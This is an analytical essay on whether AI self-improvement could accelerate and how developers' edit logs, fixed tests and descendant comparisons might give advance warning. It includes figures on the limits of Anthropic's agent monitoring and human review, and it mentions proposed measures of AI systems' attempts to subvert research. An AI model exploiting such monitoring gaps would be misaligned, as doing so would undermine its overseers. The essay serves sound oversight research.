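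Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. When he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This doesn't directly contradict METR's confidence about training compute, because running many experiments is a different use of compute from training a finished model. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, similarly objects to extrapolating the present rate, because faster coding moves the bottleneck to hardware and to checking results.

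Checking may be the tighter limit, because a company can keep only the improvements it recognises. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. People can inspect only a little of what AI agents do. According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach human reviewers. Anthropic's monitoring looks for dangerous actions rather than poor research, but the company expects human review to become the bottleneck in ordinary coding too if people can't keep up with Claude.

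The gains themselves may shrink. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential trends could be S-curves, though it has not yet seen one flatten and thinks a stall unlikely. METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. If we treat this figure as a rough estimate of the viable share, that share nearly tripled and can now grow by at most another 1.3 times. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore have come from gains that have little room to continue. The improvement also probably owes more to Claude getting better at editing code than to the code becoming more robust to changes.

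### When fragility would set the pace

The best argument that robustness is the limit is that nobody attempts changes that would probably fail, even if they would add far more when they worked. An editor might choose between small edits, which add half a point and work half the time, and complete redesigns, which add ten points but work 1% of the time. Assuming every working version is an improvement, a small edit adds 0.25 points per attempt on average and a redesign only 0.1, so a sensible editor makes small edits. If a sturdier design let 20% of redesigns work, each redesign attempt would add two points on average, eight times as much as a small edit did before, whereas making every small edit work would only double the pace.

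Robustness could thus raise the mean gain, which has no fixed ceiling, by making larger changes worth trying. But it would produce lasting acceleration only if the redesigns kept getting larger. The self-editing agents described earlier provide little evidence either way, since many of their improvements were modest additions such as better file-editing tools.

Failures also do more harm when computing power is scarce. If a company has enough computing power for ten large training runs a year and four of them fail, it still has its old model, but it has lost 40% of its chances to make a better one. Preventing all four failures would raise the number of successful runs by two thirds, which is a large gain for a company in a race, but one it can make only once.

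The checks that make up for fragility may not keep pace with the changes, either. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If engineers merged eight times as much code with the same number of such bugs per line, and the reviewer caught a third of them, about 5.3 times as many would get through as before. To avoid more incidents, the company would then need better code, better tests or a system that tolerates more bugs.

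For a company like Anthropic, the case that compute and evaluation set the pace is stronger at present than the case for robustness, because it rests on measured trends. The case for robustness depends mostly on redesigns and failures that nobody has counted publicly. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging setting. Claude found the setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two or three days. The incident supports both sides, because the infrastructure was fragile but quick repair kept the damage small. Fragility would set the pace if such faults began to appear faster than people and models could trace them.

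## Could observers tell in advance that self-improvement was about to speed up?

Benchmarks measure what a system can do now, so scores could stay flat while a lineage became easier to improve. If robustness built up first, the public would see scores plateau and then rise with no obvious cause. Two METR researchers write that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration because the risk from AI depends partly on how capable future systems will be (METR, 2026). Evaluators could see an acceleration coming only if the build-up of robustness affected something that people measure.

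### Variation that shows only when conditions change

Cryptic genetic variation consists of mutations that have no effect under present conditions but can have one when conditions change. Robustness lets such mutations accumulate. In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (2011), Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner tested whether these mutations speed up later adaptation.

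The enzyme was an RNA molecule that cuts other RNA. Hayden and colleagues chose one that still works at 80°C because they expected it to tolerate mutations well. In each of ten generations, they introduced about one mutation per molecule and kept the molecules that could still cut the usual target. They did this with two populations, A and B, and exposed B to a chemical that loosens folded RNA. By the end, neither population's activity differed significantly from its starting level, but fewer than 1% of the sampled molecules had no mutations.

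The researchers then changed the target slightly by putting a sulphur atom where the enzyme cuts. Three populations, each of about ten trillion molecules, had to adapt to the new target with far fewer new mutations per generation than before.

| Starting population | Average rise in activity per generation, up to generation 5 |
|---|---|
| A, with hidden mutations | 19.5% |
| B, with hidden mutations | 15.5% |
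| Original enzyme, without them | 2.5% |

Much of population B's gain came from a combination of four mutations that more than doubled the speed of the reaction with the new target. None of the four significantly helped with the old target, and one made the enzyme worse at cutting it. The full combination did not turn up in either population before the target changed, but many molecules in B already had two or three of the four mutations. At the start, none of the molecules sampled from the third population had three of them, and well under 1% had two.

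Anyone who measured only activity would have seen no change for ten generations. Sequencing would have revealed the mutations, but not which of them would matter. In population A, the most successful variant worked only alongside other active molecules, so even testing it alone would have missed its value. The surest way to see the advantage in advance would have been to give a sample the new target and let it evolve for a few generations.

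However, this enzyme was robust from the beginning. Variation accumulated during the flat phase, but the experiment doesn't show that robustness increased. *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme* (Hayden, Weikert and Wagner, 2012) measured the robustness of a population of RNA enzymes directly and found that it fell as the population adapted, mainly because a less robust genotype took over.

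Hidden variation may also be visible in a trait that nobody thought to check. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* describes a mutation in a nematode worm whose effect on one organ's development is normally hidden. The mutation also changes how many sperm the worms make and how fast they lay eggs, and gives them a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory.

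For an archive of self-editing agents with equal scores, a new language model or a new kind of task could serve as the new target.

### What to look for in a developer's logs

Gong and colleagues distinguish four things that an evaluator can examine: the state of a system at one time, a single accepted update, a series of updates, and a lineage of successors. Benchmark scores describe only the first. Signs of a hidden build-up would appear in the other three and in the rejected edits, so a useful log records every attempt, including failures. Each entry should include the parent, the edit, the results of parent and child on every task, and the versions of the model and the tests. They also recommend reporting the quality of candidates before screening as well as after, since screening raises the average quality of the remaining agents without improving the edits.

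Suppose a log contains 200 attempts from one month. Five quantities would be worth calculating.

- If 90 of the children run and can still edit themselves, the viable share is 45%.
- The neutral share counts viable children whose scores differ from their parents' by no more than the scores of an unchanged agent vary between tests. If there are 50, it is 25%. This is robustness itself, for the edits that this editor tends to propose.
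- If the children fail 180 of the 1,800 tasks that their parents solved, the regression rate is 10%. If unchanged agents also fail 4% of such tasks when they repeat them, the edits account for only about six points.
- The mean gain per accepted edit has to come from tasks that played no part in the decision to accept.
- The success of descendants is the best score that an agent's descendants reach within a fixed number of attempts, compared with the agent's own score.

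The thesis in the table below is that robustness builds up first and improvement then speeds up.

| Quantity | Reading for the thesis | Reading against it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable share | Rises while scores are flat | Stays level or falls until gains speed up | A stronger model makes fewer mistakes in equally fragile code |
| Neutral share | Rises before gains speed up | Stays level or falls until then | A weaker test suite misses more effects |
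| Regression rate | Falls before gains speed up | Falls only afterwards, or not at all | Easier tasks are harder to lose |
| Mean gain per accepted edit | Grows after the first three have improved | Grows while they stay level | A stronger model proposes better edits |
| Success of descendants | Later agents have better descendants than earlier ones with the same score | Equal scores lead to equal descendants throughout | Some agents get more attempts or a better model |

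The share of neutral changes is the hardest measure to interpret because a rise could precede either a speed-up or a stall. In genetic programming, this share rose as inactive code spread, and progress usually stopped when that happened.

A change in the mix of tasks can look like a trend. Suppose an agent produces a viable edit for 80% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones. If 26% of the requests are easy, it produces viable edits for 43% of all requests. If half are easy, that figure rises to 55%, although neither the agent nor its code has changed. Anthropic similarly warns that its figures for successful coding sessions can fluctuate when the workload changes.

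Changes to the tests cause more trouble if the system helps make them. Gong and colleagues point out that when developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, its blind spots may grow. The remedy for most of these problems is to keep an old editor, an old test suite and a fixed set of tasks, and reuse them on each new version.

The most direct test would copy the RNA experiment by comparing how well descendants do. A developer would take saved versions from different months that have the same score, give them the same new kind of task, and allow the same editor an equal number of attempts to improve each one. If the later versions improved faster, the lineage had gained something that the old score did not measure. Starting scores on the new task would be a poor substitute for measuring improvement. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential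 of enzymes* (2019), Baier, Hong and colleagues evolved four related enzymes towards a new function, and one that began with low fitness reached a significantly higher plateau than the others.

### How many attempts it takes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the viable share rose from 43% to 55%, but each half had only about 40 attempts. To compare two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each period needs about

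n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. For 43% and 55%, n = 7.85 × 0.4926 / 0.0144, or about 270.

| Attempts in each period | Chance of detecting a real rise from 43% to 55% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 19% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 270 | 80% |
| 360 | 90% |

A run of 80 attempts would therefore miss a real rise of this size about four times in five. Detecting a rise half as large, from 43% to 49%, would take about 1,080 attempts per period. Edits to the same parent also tend to succeed or fail together, which increases the number of attempts needed. With ten edits per parent and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the number needed to detect the larger rise grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 270 to about 510 per period.

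A monitor who repeated this test every week would eventually raise a false alarm. He's analysis of the logs used a kind of test that avoids this problem, though for a different question. Applied to the viable share, it works like a series of fair bets against the assumption that the share is still 43%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.55/0.43 after each viable edit and by 0.45/0.57 after each failure, and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the share is still 43%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the share has risen to 55%, the alarm comes after a little over 100 attempts on average. This test needs fewer attempts than the first because it treats the old share as known exactly.

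A company whose agents make thousands of edits a day could collect enough data in hours. But for changes to the training pipeline, a company doing ten large training runs a year would need 54 years to complete two periods of 270 attempts.

### What outsiders can see

The public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine are detailed enough to estimate all five quantities. They record each agent's parent, the proposed change and the result on each task. But they cover only six short runs, one of them only partly released, with models from 2024, and the system tested each agent only once.

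The companies with the strongest models publish different measures. Anthropic reports the share of its AI research that Claude does and how well people oversee its agents. According to IT之家, the oversight figures show that a live monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions as dangerous in August 2026. This is not a failure rate for edits.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) raises a similar objection to another OpenAI figure, since 3.1 workdays of running time could produce many discoveries or none. OpenAI's November follow-up,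 also under the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), covers agent use and its cost relative to human labour, researchers' time and opinions, lines of code, experiments and an index of model capabilities. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

| Quantity | Darwin Gödel Machine logs | Closest measure from Anthropic or OpenAI |
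|---|---|---|
| Viable share | Every attempt | Share of coding sessions or research tasks that succeed |
| Neutral share | Rough estimate, because of noise | None |
| Regression rate | Results on each task | A retrospective study of bugs behind past incidents |
| Mean gain per accepted edit | Parent and child scores | Speed-up on a fixed coding test |
| Success of descendants | Full family tree | Scores of successive models |

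Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the same training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Since the starting code never changes, the test isolates the model's editing skill. No published measure does the reverse, giving the same editor successive versions of a company's own code to show whether the code is becoming easier to modify.

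Even proposals for better reporting leave most of this out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests 14 measures, including researchers' time, the share of spending that goes on computing, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. The measure closest to a regression rate is the share of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, at each level of human oversight. Chan and colleagues rate it the most laborious of their oversight measures for companies to track. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive measures, possibly with only industry-wide totals.

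### Would the warning come in time?

The optimistic case is that developers have most of the necessary records and that a speed-up takes time to arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a delay between an improvement in an AI system and the resulting increase in research productivity. If the delay were six months and a developer detected the improvement in two, it would have four months to respond. But the delay can change over time in this model, and automating more of the research would presumably shorten it.

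Recent evidence is less encouraging, because it describes an acceleration that had already begun. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is about the speed of research and the second is about how quickly the models improved.

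There may also be no build-up before a speed-up. Someone monitoring the viable share would miss a speed-up caused by new training methods, as the one in 2024 seems to have been, and might raise false alarms during plateaus that no speed-up followed.

A warning sign is less informative the more often it appears without a speed-up following. Suppose one plateau in ten ends in a speed-up, and the viable share rises during 80% of those plateaus and 30% of the others. A rise increases the probability of a speed-up from 10% to only 23%. If later versions also improve faster on a new kind of task, and do so before 80% of speed-ups but during only 10% of other plateaus, the probability reaches 70%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, but it suggests that the test on new tasks would be much more informative than the viable share alone.

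Only the developers can run that test on the most capable systems today, because it requires saved versions of those systems and an editor to modify them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. They could run the test too if that access includes old versions of its agents and permission to experiment on them.
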